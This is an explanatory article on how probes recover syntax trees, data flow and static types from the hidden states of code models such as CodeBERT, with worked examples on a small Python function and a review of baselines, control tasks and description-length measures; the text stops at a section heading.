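# Syntax trees, data flow and types recovered by probes on code models

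## What are syntax trees, data flow and static types, and how does a probe look for them in a code model?

Code models are language models trained on source code. They process a program as a sequence of tokens, the words and symbols in file order, and learn by predicting missing tokens. Programs also have structure that isn't explicit in the sequence. Statements sit inside other statements, variables take their values from other variables, and each expression yields a particular kind of value. A compiler works out this structure by fixed rules. Most code models never received the compiler's results, and since about 2021 researchers have studied how much of the structure the models compute anyway.

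A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and recalculates that vector several times before producing its output. Researchers usually study these vectors with a probe, a small separate model that takes them as input and learns to predict one property of the program, such as the grammatical role of a token. If the probe succeeds on programs outside its training data, the vectors carry information about that property. In *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, Karmakar and Robbes (2021) adopted the method from research on natural language, where it was already common. They knew of only one earlier attempt on code, a coarse test of whether a model could tell programming languages apart.

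### One program and its structure

The following Python function returns `x`, or `limit` if `x` is larger.

```
1   def cap_value(x: int, limit: int):
2       y = x
3       if y > limit:
4           y = limit
5       return y
```

A lexical analyser first cuts the text into tokens. Line 2 yields three (`y`, `=` and `x`), and the whole function yields 25. Python's *lexical analysis* reference describes additional tokens for line ends and changes of indentation. The parser needs these because only the indentation shows that line 4 belongs to the `if` and line 5 does not.

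From the tokens the parser builds an abstract syntax tree (AST), a tree with grammar categories as inner nodes and tokens as leaves. With the node names of Python's *ast* module, and without a few details, the tree looks like this:

```
FunctionDef cap_value
├─ arg x: int
├─ arg limit: int
├─ Assign
│  ├─ Name y (Store)
│  └─ Name x (Load)
├─ If
│  ├─ Compare >
│  │  ├─ Name y (Load)
│  │  └─ Name limit (Load)
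│  └─ Assign
│     ├─ Name y (Store)
│     └─ Name limit (Load)
└─ Return
   └─ Name y (Load)
```

`Store` marks a variable that receives a value, and `Load` marks one that supplies a value. The two assignments look alike in the text, but in the syntax tree one is a direct child of the function node and the other is a child of the `If` node.

Python's own syntax tree has no nodes for colons or brackets. Several of the probing studies instead use tree-sitter, a parser that produces a concrete syntax tree with a node for every token, including commas. Researchers still call this tree an AST. The extra nodes are convenient for probing because a code model computes vectors for commas too, and each comma has a node to match.

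Data flow is a different structure over the same program, in which each edge links one occurrence of a variable to the place its value comes from or is computed from. *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) calls this relation "where-the-value-comes-from". The example has the following data flow.

| Occurrence | Source of its value |
|---|---|
| `x`, line 2 | parameter `x`, line 1 |
| `y`, line 2 | `x`, line 2 |
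| `y`, line 3 | `y`, line 2 |
| `limit`, line 3 | parameter `limit`, line 1 |
| `limit`, line 4 | parameter `limit`, line 1 |
| `y`, line 4 | `limit`, line 4 |
| `y`, line 5 | `y`, line 2, or `y`, line 4 |

The last row has two sources because the function's return value depends on whether the branch ran. Renaming `y` throughout or changing the parser would leave every edge in place. Guo and colleagues point out that different grammars for the same source code produce different trees but the same data flow.

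Compilers also use coarser graphs, with whole statements as nodes. A control-flow graph shows the orders in which statements can run. In the example, line 2 leads to line 3, line 3 leads to line 4 if the comparison holds and otherwise to line 5, and line 4 leads to line 5. The edges of a dependence graph show which statements affect others, through data or through a branch. *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, 1987) gives the standard definitions. A data dependence exists between two statements if swapping them could give a variable a wrong value. Tracing values from the statements that set them to the statements that use them gives three data dependences in the example: line 3 on line 2, line 5 on line 2, and line 5 on line 4.

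Control dependence is defined in terms of post-dominance. A node W post-dominates a node V if every path from V to the end of the program passes through W. A statement Y is control dependent on a condition X if Y does not post-dominate X, and there is a path from X to Y on which Y post-dominates every node in between. Line 4 is control dependent on line 3 because the program can get from line 3 to its end without running line 4, and the path from line 3 to line 4 has no nodes in between. Line 5 is not control dependent on line 3 because every path from line 3 to the end passes through line 5, so the `if` affects what the function returns but not whether it returns.

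The static type of an expression is the kind of value it can have, as far as can be determined without running the program. The programmer declared `x` and `limit` as `int` (whole numbers) but didn't declare a type for `y`. A type checker infers `int` for `y` on line 2 from the type of `x`, gives the comparison `y > limit` the type `bool` (true or false), and gives the function the return type `int`. The AST has fields for the declared types, but inferring the rest requires further computation that uses data flow. If the programmer had declared `limit` as `float` (a number with decimals), a checker would have to either reject line 4 or give `y` on line 5 a type that covers both of its sources.

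A parser returns one correct tree for a valid program, but data flow analysis is approximate. Ferrante and colleagues note that finding the exact relation between definitions and uses is an unsolvable problem, so a compiler uses the set of all possible relations instead. For example, if every caller of `cap_value` passes an `x` below the limit, line 4 never runs and the returned value always comes from line 2, but the analysis still lists both sources. Data flow probes are trained on labels of this kind, so even a probe with a perfect score would not identify which source supplies the value in a given run.

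All of this is implicit in the token sequence. The four occurrences of `y` are the same string, and nothing next to the last one refers to line 2 or line 4. The type of `y` appears nowhere in the text.

### From tokens to hidden states

Code models split text into smaller pieces than a compiler does. Their vocabulary consists of subwords, which are frequent fragments that an algorithm such as byte-pair encoding builds by repeatedly merging character sequences that often appear next to each other. Common words stay whole, while rarer names are split into several subwords. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, give the example of the Java name `getStatus`, which splits into `get` and `Status`. A tokeniser might split `cap_value` in a similar way. Because the splits depend on frequency, they match grammatical boundaries only by chance.

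The model looks up a starting vector for each subword in a table and adds information about the subword's position. The four occurrences of `y` therefore start with vectors that differ only in their position information. Layer 1 takes these vectors and produces a new one for each subword, layer 2 does the same with layer 1's output, and so on up to the last layer. A hidden state is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer.

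Information travels between tokens through attention. Within a layer the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To update the `y` on line 5, it compares the query of that `y` with the key of every token, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values. For all tokens at once, in the notation of Guo and colleagues, one such operation is

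softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. The mask M contains zeros where attention may go and minus infinity where it may not, which forces the weight there to zero. A layer runs several of these operations, or heads, side by side (GraphCodeBERT has 12 per layer) and then passes each token's result through a small network of its own. After a few layers the hidden state of the last `y` can contain information about line 2, line 4 and the condition between them. Whether it does depends on what training has made useful.

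The model families differ in their attention masks. In an encoder model, tokens can attend to the text on both sides, so the hidden state of `y` on line 2 can reflect the return statement on line 5. In a decoder-only model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier text. The hidden state of `y` on line 2 therefore can't reflect line 5, and any hidden state that carries the link between the two lines must be at line 5 or later. An encoder-decoder model combines both designs. Its encoder processes the whole input, and its decoder writes the output token by token while attending to the encoder's vectors. Probing studies often examine only the encoder.

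Encoder models mostly learn by masked language modelling, in which 15% of the tokens are chosen at random and the model is trained to predict the originals. Usually, a placeholder replaces 80% of the chosen tokens, a random token replaces another 10%, and the rest stay unchanged. Decoder-only models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. After `return` on line 5, `x`, `limit` and `y` are all legal Python, so information about how the function has used its variables would help a model choose between them. Karmakar and Robbes similarly argue that a model that completes code well has to predict a next token that the grammar allows, so it often has to identify node types implicitly.

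### The models under study

Most of the early studies use CodeBERT, which Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) built on RoBERTa, an encoder model for English text. CodeBERT has the same architecture as RoBERTa, with 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and 125 million parameters, and the final version started training from RoBERTa's weights. The training data consisted of 2.1 million functions with documentation and 6.4 million without, taken from public GitHub repositories and written in Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go. CodeBERT was trained to restore masked tokens and to detect replaced ones. For the second task, two simple word-sequence models proposed plausible substitutes, and CodeBERT predicted whether each token was the original.

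The table sets CodeBERT beside the other models that come up most often.

| Model | Family | Layers | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT (2020) | encoder | 12 | RoBERTa with further training on code and documentation |
| GraphCodeBERT (2020) | encoder | 12 | CodeBERT with further training that includes data-flow graphs |
| PLBART (2021) | encoder-decoder | 6 + 6 | 140 million parameters; Java and Python functions, plus English descriptions |
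| CodeT5 (2021) | encoder-decoder | 12 + 12 | 220 million parameters; eight languages, with extra training tasks about variable names |
| StarCoder (2023) | decoder-only | 40 | about 15 billion parameters; from the open BigCode project |
| CodeLlama (2023) | decoder-only | 32 | Meta's Llama 2 with further training on code; figures for the 7-billion-parameter version |

These models are all obsolete as programming tools, but they still appear in this literature because their weights are public. A probe needs a model's hidden states, which commercial models that return only text do not provide.

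CodeBERT was trained on code as a plain sequence of tokens. A variant trained on tokens in the order of a walk through the abstract syntax tree did no better at generating text. The released model therefore never received a tree, and any trace of one in its hidden states must have come from learning to guess tokens. In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) first plotted the attention weights in CodeBERT's fifth layer for a short Python snippet. The tokens formed blocks, one of which was `if exit_code is not None`, whose words sit in one branch of the tree. The researchers recognised that a plot of one snippet proves little, so they went on to systematic measurements.

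Probing also has a practical motive. In *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) cite work in which replacing or inserting a few tokens made code models give unreasonable results. They argue that people could trust the output of such models if the models understood code almost perfectly, and that it is therefore worth finding out what the models have learned about code.

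### The probing procedure

The researcher first freezes the code model's weights, so whatever the probe finds was already in the model. They then run each program through the model and store the hidden states at every layer. In CodeBERT, this gives 12 vectors of 768 numbers for each subword, not counting the input embeddings.

Code models can split a code token into several subwords, which parsers don't use, so the subword vectors have to be matched to the parser's tokens. The common solution, also used in *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022), is to average the vectors of the subwords that make up each code token. If `cap_value` is split in two, the mean of the two vectors represents the name. For a property of a whole function, such as the depth of its tree, Troshin and Chirkova average over all subwords in the snippet. Ma and colleagues need vectors for stretches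 of code of varying length, such as a full statement, so they use a small attention layer that learns how much to weight each token in the stretch. They also run the programs through automatic formatters first to make the alignment easier.

Software generates the labels, a large advantage over natural language, where people often have to annotate sentences by hand. Tree-sitter produces the syntax trees. For control flow and dependences, Ma and colleagues use Joern, a static analyser (a tool that examines programs without running them). A short script can then turn each tree or graph into thousands of small questions with known answers.

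A probe receives one vector to predict the role of a single token and two to predict an edge between tokens. In the data-flow task of Troshin and Chirkova, the input for the `y` on line 2 and the `y` on line 5 would be their two vectors joined end to end, which is 1,536 numbers for CodeBERT, and the probe would classify the pair as "comes from", "computed from" or no edge. They add about as many unconnected pairs as connected ones, choosing tokens of suitable kinds so that the negative examples are plausible. A structural probe handles a whole tree at once by learning a linear map under which distances between token vectors match distances in the tree. In the AST above, the `y` in the comparison is two steps from `limit` and five steps from the `y` in the return statement. A successful map would therefore put that `y` closer to `limit` than to the other `y`, even though the two `y` tokens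 are identical strings.

Training the probe is ordinary supervised learning. The simplest probe is a linear classifier, which multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and chooses the label with the highest score in Wh + b. Training adjusts W and b until the correct labels tend to score highest. Karmakar and Robbes use such a classifier to sort tokens into 20 kinds of AST node. On CodeBERT it has 20 × 768 weights and 20 biases, or 15,380 parameters, compared with 125 million in CodeBERT itself. They deliberately keep it small, because a classifier without hidden layers has to rely on what the model's hidden states already contain.

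Some probes are not linear. Ma and colleagues put a multi-layer network on top of their attention layer. This network can detect patterns that a linear classifier can't, but it can also learn more of the task itself. Troshin and Chirkova tried a three-layer network alongside their linear probes and got similar results. Baselines and control tasks help estimate how much of a score comes from the probe.

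Researchers score a probe on code it did not train on. Hernández López and colleagues use 20,000 snippets per programming language for training, 4,000 for testing and 2,000 for decisions such as when to stop training. Troshin and Chirkova use 10,000 Java functions for most of their tasks and divide the data into four parts, using each in turn as the test set. When they compare models, they pick each model's best layer on one part and report the average over the other three, so that the choice of layer does not inflate the score.

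The researcher then repeats the training and testing at every layer with a new probe, so a single property requires 12 probes for CodeBERT and 40 for StarCoder. If a linear probe can read a property at layer 5 but hardly at all at layer 12, the upper layers may still encode it in a form that a linear classifier cannot separate.

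## What does a high probe score show, and what must it be compared with?

A parser computes the abstract syntax tree from the program text alone, so any set of vectors that preserves the tokens and their order also determines the tree. As Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from such vectors if it has enough training data. In the extreme case, the probe would become a parser itself and score well even on a code model that had learned nothing about syntax. A probe can also score 95% because simple guessing already works on the task.

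The methods for separating these explanations come from research on natural language. The usual test tasks there are predicting part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) and dependency trees, which link each word to the word it grammatically depends on. Most of the methods work on code with small changes.

### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned the problem into a formal objection. They define the amount that a representation R holds about a property T as the mutual information

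I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before one knows anything, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows R. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that computation cannot add information. If S is the text and f is any function, then I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S). A language model is such a function, so its hidden states cannot hold more information about syntax than the text does. They don't hold less either, under the mild assumption that two different inputs never produce exactly the same vectors. In that case one could in principle work back from the vectors to the text and compute the property from there.

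Code is an especially clear case because a parser can determine the tree exactly from the text. H(T | S) is therefore zero, and the text contains all the information about the tree. By the theorem, CodeBERT's hidden states also contain all of it, as do those of a network with random weights, because the proof does not depend on training.

Pimentel and colleagues also drew a conclusion about which probe to use. A probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information,

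I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

where H_q is the probe's average error in bits. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so they recommend the best-performing probe regardless of its size. In their framework there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the structure.

The main reply is that probes measure how easily information can be extracted, not how much of it exists. A trained model may represent syntax so that a simple function can read it, whereas reading it from the raw tokens would take a full parser. Ease of extraction matters because each layer of the model also applies a limited computation to the vectors below it. If a small probe can read some information, it is more plausible that the next layer can too, although the model may not use it. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this interpretation but objected that hardly anyone had defined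 ease of extraction, and that counting a probe's layers was not a good enough definition.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) later proposed measuring the information that a learner can extract from a limited number of examples. By this measure, representations do differ. With very little data, BERT's large vectors made less information available than a simple distribution over the labels. With plentiful English data, a related model called ALBERT made more available than the other context-sensitive models tested.

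### Baselines from weakest to strictest

If a score depends on the probe and the data as well as on the model, it has to be compared with scores obtained without part of what the model contributes. The weakest comparison is with the majority-class score, which comes from always giving the most common answer. The function `cap_value` from the previous section has 25 tokens, which form 300 pairs, and only 8 are data-flow edges. Answering "no edge" every time would be right for 97% of the pairs. Troshin and Chirkova used a balanced sample of pairs, which lowers the majority-class score to about 50%. Beating that score shows only that the probe has made some use of its input.

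A lookup table is a stricter baseline. It gives each token the label that the same string had most often in the training data. Keywords and operators such as `return` and `>` nearly always have the same role, so the table gets them right without any context. Variable names are harder because their roles change. In `cap_value`, the names `x`, `y` and `limit` occur nine times, each time as a parameter, a `Store` or a `Load`. Even a table built from this very function would label only five of the nine correctly. For example, `y` is `Store` twice and `Load` twice, so the table gets two of those four wrong. A probe that beats the table must have information beyond the token's identity, but an overall average can hide this because the easy tokens outnumber the informative ones.

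For properties of a whole function, such as the depth of its tree, the simplest comparison is program length, because longer functions tend to have deeper trees. A bag of words counts each token and ignores order, so it includes the length as well as details such as the number of `if` and `for` tokens, which predicts the number of branches well. A probe's score is evidence about order or nesting only if it beats the bag of words.

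Sentence length can even predict part of a complete tree. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) built a baseline for English that ignores the words. For each sentence length, they counted how often each pair of positions was linked in the training trees, then always predicted the tree made of the most frequent links. A structural probe on BERT, an encoder model for English, beat this baseline by only 0.078 in rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances, where a perfect score is 1. Short sentences are easy to guess this way because five words, for example, allow only 125 trees without labels or directions, and some are far more common than others.

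The embedding baseline runs the same probe on the token vectors that enter layer 1. Besides each token's identity and position, these vectors hold whatever training has stored in the embedding table, such as which words behave alike, but nothing about the surrounding tokens. Pimentel and colleagues made a similar comparison between a multilingual BERT and fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's vectors had more estimated information about part-of-speech tags in only five of eleven languages. They had more about the labels of dependency links in all eleven, but the gain was at most 12% of the initial uncertainty. The largest gain was in English, where 0.45 of the initial 4.48 bits remained with BERT and 1.00 with fastText. So most of the score on part-of-speech tags comes from the words themselves, and a high score on that task is weak evidence that a model encodes context.

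A probe can score clearly higher on a model's later layers than on its embeddings even if those layers have learned nothing. The untrained baseline keeps the embedding table but gives the layers above it random weights. Those layers still mix each token's vector with those of its neighbours, so the probe receives some context and can learn to interpret it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) made this comparison on ELMo, an English language model from 2018 that uses recurrent layers instead of attention. The table gives accuracy (%) on four of the paper's seven tasks, and its last two columns are for the first layer above the embeddings.

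| Task | Embeddings | Random weights | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Type of a given phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Type of link between two given words | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 |

On links between words, the trained model scored 13.1 points higher than the embeddings, but random layers alone scored 9.4 points higher. On phrase types, the trained model gained 10.5 points and random layers only 1.7, so most of that improvement depended on training. If the embeddings had been the only baseline, the two results would have looked similar.

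Comparing a code model with one trained only on natural language tests whether the structure comes from training on code. RoBERTa is a good choice for comparison with CodeBERT because CodeBERT started from it. If the two score equally, CodeBERT's hidden states may still encode syntax, but its further training on code doesn't explain why. General abilities, such as tracking brackets or matching repeated words, would be enough. Web text can include code, so a good score for RoBERTa does not prove that it learned the structure from English alone.

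### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn by itself by giving it a meaningless control task. Unlike a baseline, which changes the vectors, a control task keeps the vectors and changes the labels. Each distinct word gets one random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. For the variable roles in `cap_value`, a random draw might assign `Load` to `y`, `Parameter` to `x` and `Store` to `limit`.

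| Occurrence | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| `y`, line 2 | `Store` | `Load` |
| `x`, line 2 | `Load` | `Parameter` |
| `y`, line 3 | `Load` | `Load` |
| `limit`, line 3 | `Load` | `Store` |
| `y`, line 4 | `Store` | `Load` |
| `limit`, line 4 | `Load` | `Store` |
| `y`, line 5 | `Load` | `Load` |

The model's training cannot have prepared it for these labels, because the researcher invented them afterwards. The probe can get them right only by recognising the token in its hidden state and memorising the label that goes with it. Hewitt and Liang then define

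selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A high value means that the probe does well on the real task but has little capacity for memorising arbitrary labels. They tested probes on ELMo's first layer with newspaper text and 45 part-of-speech tags. They also tested the prediction of dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word each word attaches to. The control version of that task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, the first word or the last word.

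| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

A bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of vectors. On part of speech, the hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy and a great deal of memorisation. Shrinking it from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

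Selectivity also changed how ELMo's layers compared. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the first layer, 96.6% on the second and 96.3% on an untrained network, so the second layer looked barely better than random weights. But its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of a word is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on properties the model has computed.

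Pimentel and colleagues disagree with this use of control tasks. They note that a control task is solved best by a table that returns each word's training label and guesses the most common label for unknown words. A probe therefore scores higher on selectivity if it is bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves a lot of memorising too. They also dispute the evidence that less selective probes mislead. Hewitt and Liang had found that the larger probe often mislabelled proper nouns ending in -s as plurals, which they took as a sign that the probe itself was combining cues. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe still made fewer errors overall.

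*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a control score reflects the probe alone. Random labels are also easier to learn when word identity is easy to read from the hidden state. The paper's probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

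The disagreement matters less in practice. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared selectivity with Pimentel and colleagues' control measure on part-of-speech tagging in English, French and Spanish, and found that the two largely agreed on which probes to prefer. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy.

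On a control task, a probe can only memorise labels for words it saw in training, so its score cannot exceed the share of those words in the test data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Programmers constantly invent names, so many identifiers in the test programs may be new. The control score would then be low, and selectivity high, for a reason unrelated to the code model. Computing both the control score and the real task score only on tokens that also occur in the training data removes this effect.

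### Description length

Voita and Titov replace accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of reaching it. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels and no probe, each label takes log₂ K bits, or 4.3 bits for the 20 kinds of AST node that Karmakar and Robbes used. If both had the same trained probe, a label would take −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.015 bits at p = 0.99. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must also convey it in some form. A probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary labels takes more bits to convey than one that has learned a simple rule.

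Voita and Titov calculate the total in two ways. The online code never sends the probe itself. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at full price, and then she and Bob each train an identical probe on them. She uses this probe to encode the labels up to the 0.2% mark, both retrain on everything sent so far, and the process continues with blocks that roughly double in size. The total length is

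L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, θᵢ is the probe after training on the first i blocks, and p_θᵢ is the probability it gives to the correct labels of the next block. If the labels follow a pattern that is easy to read from the hidden states, the probe learns it from a few examples and the later blocks are cheap.

The variational code charges for the probe directly:

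L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(y | x)]

Here α is a distribution over probe weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe how far the weights have moved, and the second is the number needed to describe the labels y given the hidden states x. Training minimises the sum, so it also removes parts of the probe that take more bits to describe than they save on the labels.

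Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's embeddings, the probe scored higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the variational code was shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits against 267. At the first layer, the figures were 85 and 470. On the embeddings, training also shrank the probe for real tags to 33 and 49 units in its upper two layers, while the probe for random tags kept 214 and 137. Across 10 settings of probe size and depth, accuracy on the embeddings was higher for the random tags in 8, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all 10.

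The measure also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly. For phrase types, the online code needed 1,149 kilobits with the embeddings, 1,081 with random layers and 570 with the trained first layer. But when the task was deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly longer for ELMo's trained second layer than for a random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits).

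Description length partly answers the information-theoretic objection. Mutual information limits how far the labels can be compressed, and that limit is the same for any representation that preserves the text. But the number of bits needed to describe the probe varies, and a well-organised representation needs fewer. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

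### Surface cues that inflate syntax probes

A probe can pass all these comparisons and still rely on something other than syntax. In ordinary text, grammar correlates with meaning. Dogs usually bark, so a probe could link "dog" to "barks" without any grammatical analysis. To test this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell took the test sentences of an annotated English corpus and replaced words with invented ones in the same grammatical form, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". This left every syntax tree unchanged. They trained probes for BERT, RoBERTa and the decoder-only GPT-2 on normal sentences, then evaluated them on the nonsense ones.

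If the probes had relied only on syntax, their scores would have stayed the same on nonsense sentences. One type of probe, scored by the percentage of correct tree edges, lost 15.4 points on average, though BERT still led the best baseline by 20.4 points. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over the length-based tree fell from 0.078 to 0.037 and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking every word to the next. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes were trained on normal sentences and may have picked up cues about meaning that were useful there. Settling that question would require training probes on nonsense sentences as well.

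A probe can also score well by linking neighbouring words, because most grammatical links are short. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on BERT-large and on two decoder-only models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. They tested the probes on normal text and on 80,000 artificial sentences that vary one factor at a time. To vary distance alone, they put adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points.

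Nearby nouns also caused errors. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". Distance had such a strong effect that, in sentences with clauses nested inside each other, the probes did best on the innermost subject and verb, which are the most deeply nested but stand side by side. The probes still performed far better than a baseline that used only word distance, so proximity explains only part of their success.

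Word predictability made almost no difference in this study, and Diego-Simón and colleagues infer that probes should cope better with nonsense than with long distances. That fits poorly with the drop on invented words, but the two tests differ because the model has seen surprising words in training, whereas it has learned no meaning for invented ones.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, broke down the overall score by type of grammatical link. In BERT's best layer, the structural probe recovered 81.5% of all links, but the share varied widely by type, with fixed expressions such as "as well as" near the top and links between whole clauses near the bottom. A regression on three quantities explained 74% of the variation: the average distance between the linked words, the spread of those distances, and the diversity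 of the words that can head the link. Links were harder to recover when they were long or when many dissimilar words could head them. The researchers interpret the effect of diversity as a limit on abstraction, since a fully abstract representation of a grammatical relation would not depend on the words that fill it. The same pattern appeared in four other models.

They also probed a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words in random order. The probe recovered at most 9.3% of the links, and the effect of distance nearly vanished. The correct links were the same as before, so neither the annotations nor the scoring method can have produced the result for BERT, which depends on what a model learns from word order.

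In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of correlated cues by predicting hidden states from a set of features, rather than predicting grammar from hidden states. The features included the words' fixed fastText vectors and their grammatical properties. They then removed one group of features at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became. For BERT, removing the word vectors worsened the prediction more than removing the grammatical properties did, but removing the grammatical properties still worsened it when the word vectors were kept. Grammar in BERT's hidden states is therefore not just a by-product of word identity, at least as far as fixed word vectors capture that identity. The method is limited to linear relationships, and its results depend on the features the researchers chose.

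### The same tests for code

Code is easier to manipulate than English, because a parser can confirm that a change has left the structure intact. The closest equivalent of the nonsense-word test is to rename the identifiers:

```
1   def f1(v1: int, v2: int):
2       v3 = v1
3       if v3 > v2:
4           v3 = v2
5       return v3
```

Apart from the names, this function has the same syntax tree, data flow and types as `cap_value`, but it no longer has the name `limit` to suggest a number or a comparison. If a probe trained on normal code does worse here, a second probe trained on renamed code can help show why. If the score recovers, the hidden states still carried the structure and the original probe had relied on names. If the second probe also fails, the code model itself probably needs familiar names to compute the structure. Placeholders such as `v1` are also unusual in long programs,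 so it is worth repeating the test with ordinary names from unrelated code.

After consistent renaming, every occurrence of a variable still has the same spelling, so a probe could find many data-flow edges by matching strings. In `cap_value`, six of the eight edges join two occurrences of the same name. The test data should therefore include pairs with the same name and no edge, such as the `y` on line 3 and the `y` on line 4.

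Distance needs a similar control. In `cap_value`, the `y` and the `x` on line 2 are two tokens apart, and so are the `limit` on line 4 and the `y` on line 5. In the syntax tree, the first pair is two steps apart and the second pair five. A probe that relies on proximity would treat both pairs alike, so comparing pairs at equal token distance shows whether the probe has found more than proximity. Researchers can also move linked tokens further apart without changing the link, as Diego-Simón and colleagues did with adverbs. Adding an unrelated assignment such as `n = 0` between lines 4 and 5 moves the returned `y` further from its sources, but the sources stay the same.

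## Can the whole syntax tree of a program be recovered from a code model?

A probe can predict the node type of a single token without showing how the tokens fit together into a tree. In 2022, two groups tried to recover the tree itself. Wan and colleagues predicted its shape, and Hernández López and colleagues used a method called the AST-Probe to predict both its shape and its labels. Both did much better than their baselines. However, the AST-Probe missed about a quarter of the correct nodes in Python, and RoBERTa, a model for English text, came close to the models trained on code.

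### Distances in the tree

Wan and colleagues used a structural probe. Its linear map is a matrix B, and the squared distance between two mapped vectors is the predicted number of steps between their tokens in the tree:

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

With enough dimensions, the squared distances between nodes can exactly match the path lengths in any tree. Suppose each edge of the tree has its own axis, and each node lies one unit along the axis of every edge between it and the root. Two nodes then differ by one unit on the axis of each edge on the path between them and agree on all other axes, so their squared distance equals the number of edges on the path. For example, the squared distance between the `y` and the `limit` of the comparison in `cap_value` is 2.

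Training looks for the B that minimises

Σ_c (1/|c|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |

where c runs over the code snippets, |c| is the number of tokens in a snippet, and d_T is the true number of edges between two tokens. Dividing by |c|² stops long snippets from dominating, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. The training snippets had at most 100 tokens. For the evaluation, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between predicted and true distances and averaged it over snippets of 5 to 50 tokens. The results for Python were:

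| Vectors | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CodeBERT, embedding baseline | 0.60 |
| CodeBERT, layer 1 | 0.69 |
| CodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.85 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.86 |

The embedding baseline is high, probably because tokens that are close together in the text are often close in the tree too. The layers raise the score from 0.60 to 0.85, but this experiment had no untrained baseline and didn't include RoBERTa, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from training on code. GraphCodeBERT scored slightly higher than CodeBERT at every layer, which Wan and colleagues took as a sign that building syntax into training helps. But GraphCodeBERT's extra training data describes data flow, not syntax, and its lead at layer 5 is only 0.01.

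A high correlation also does not mean that the whole tree has been recovered. Wan and colleagues argue that distances determine the tree because two nodes at distance 1 must be neighbours. This argument works for English dependency trees, in which every node is a word. In an abstract syntax tree the tokens are leaves, and any two are at least two steps apart, so it does not apply. A complete and exact table of distances between leaves would determine the tree's shape, apart from the position of the root, but the probe's distances are approximate and do not include grammar categories.

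### Trees without any training

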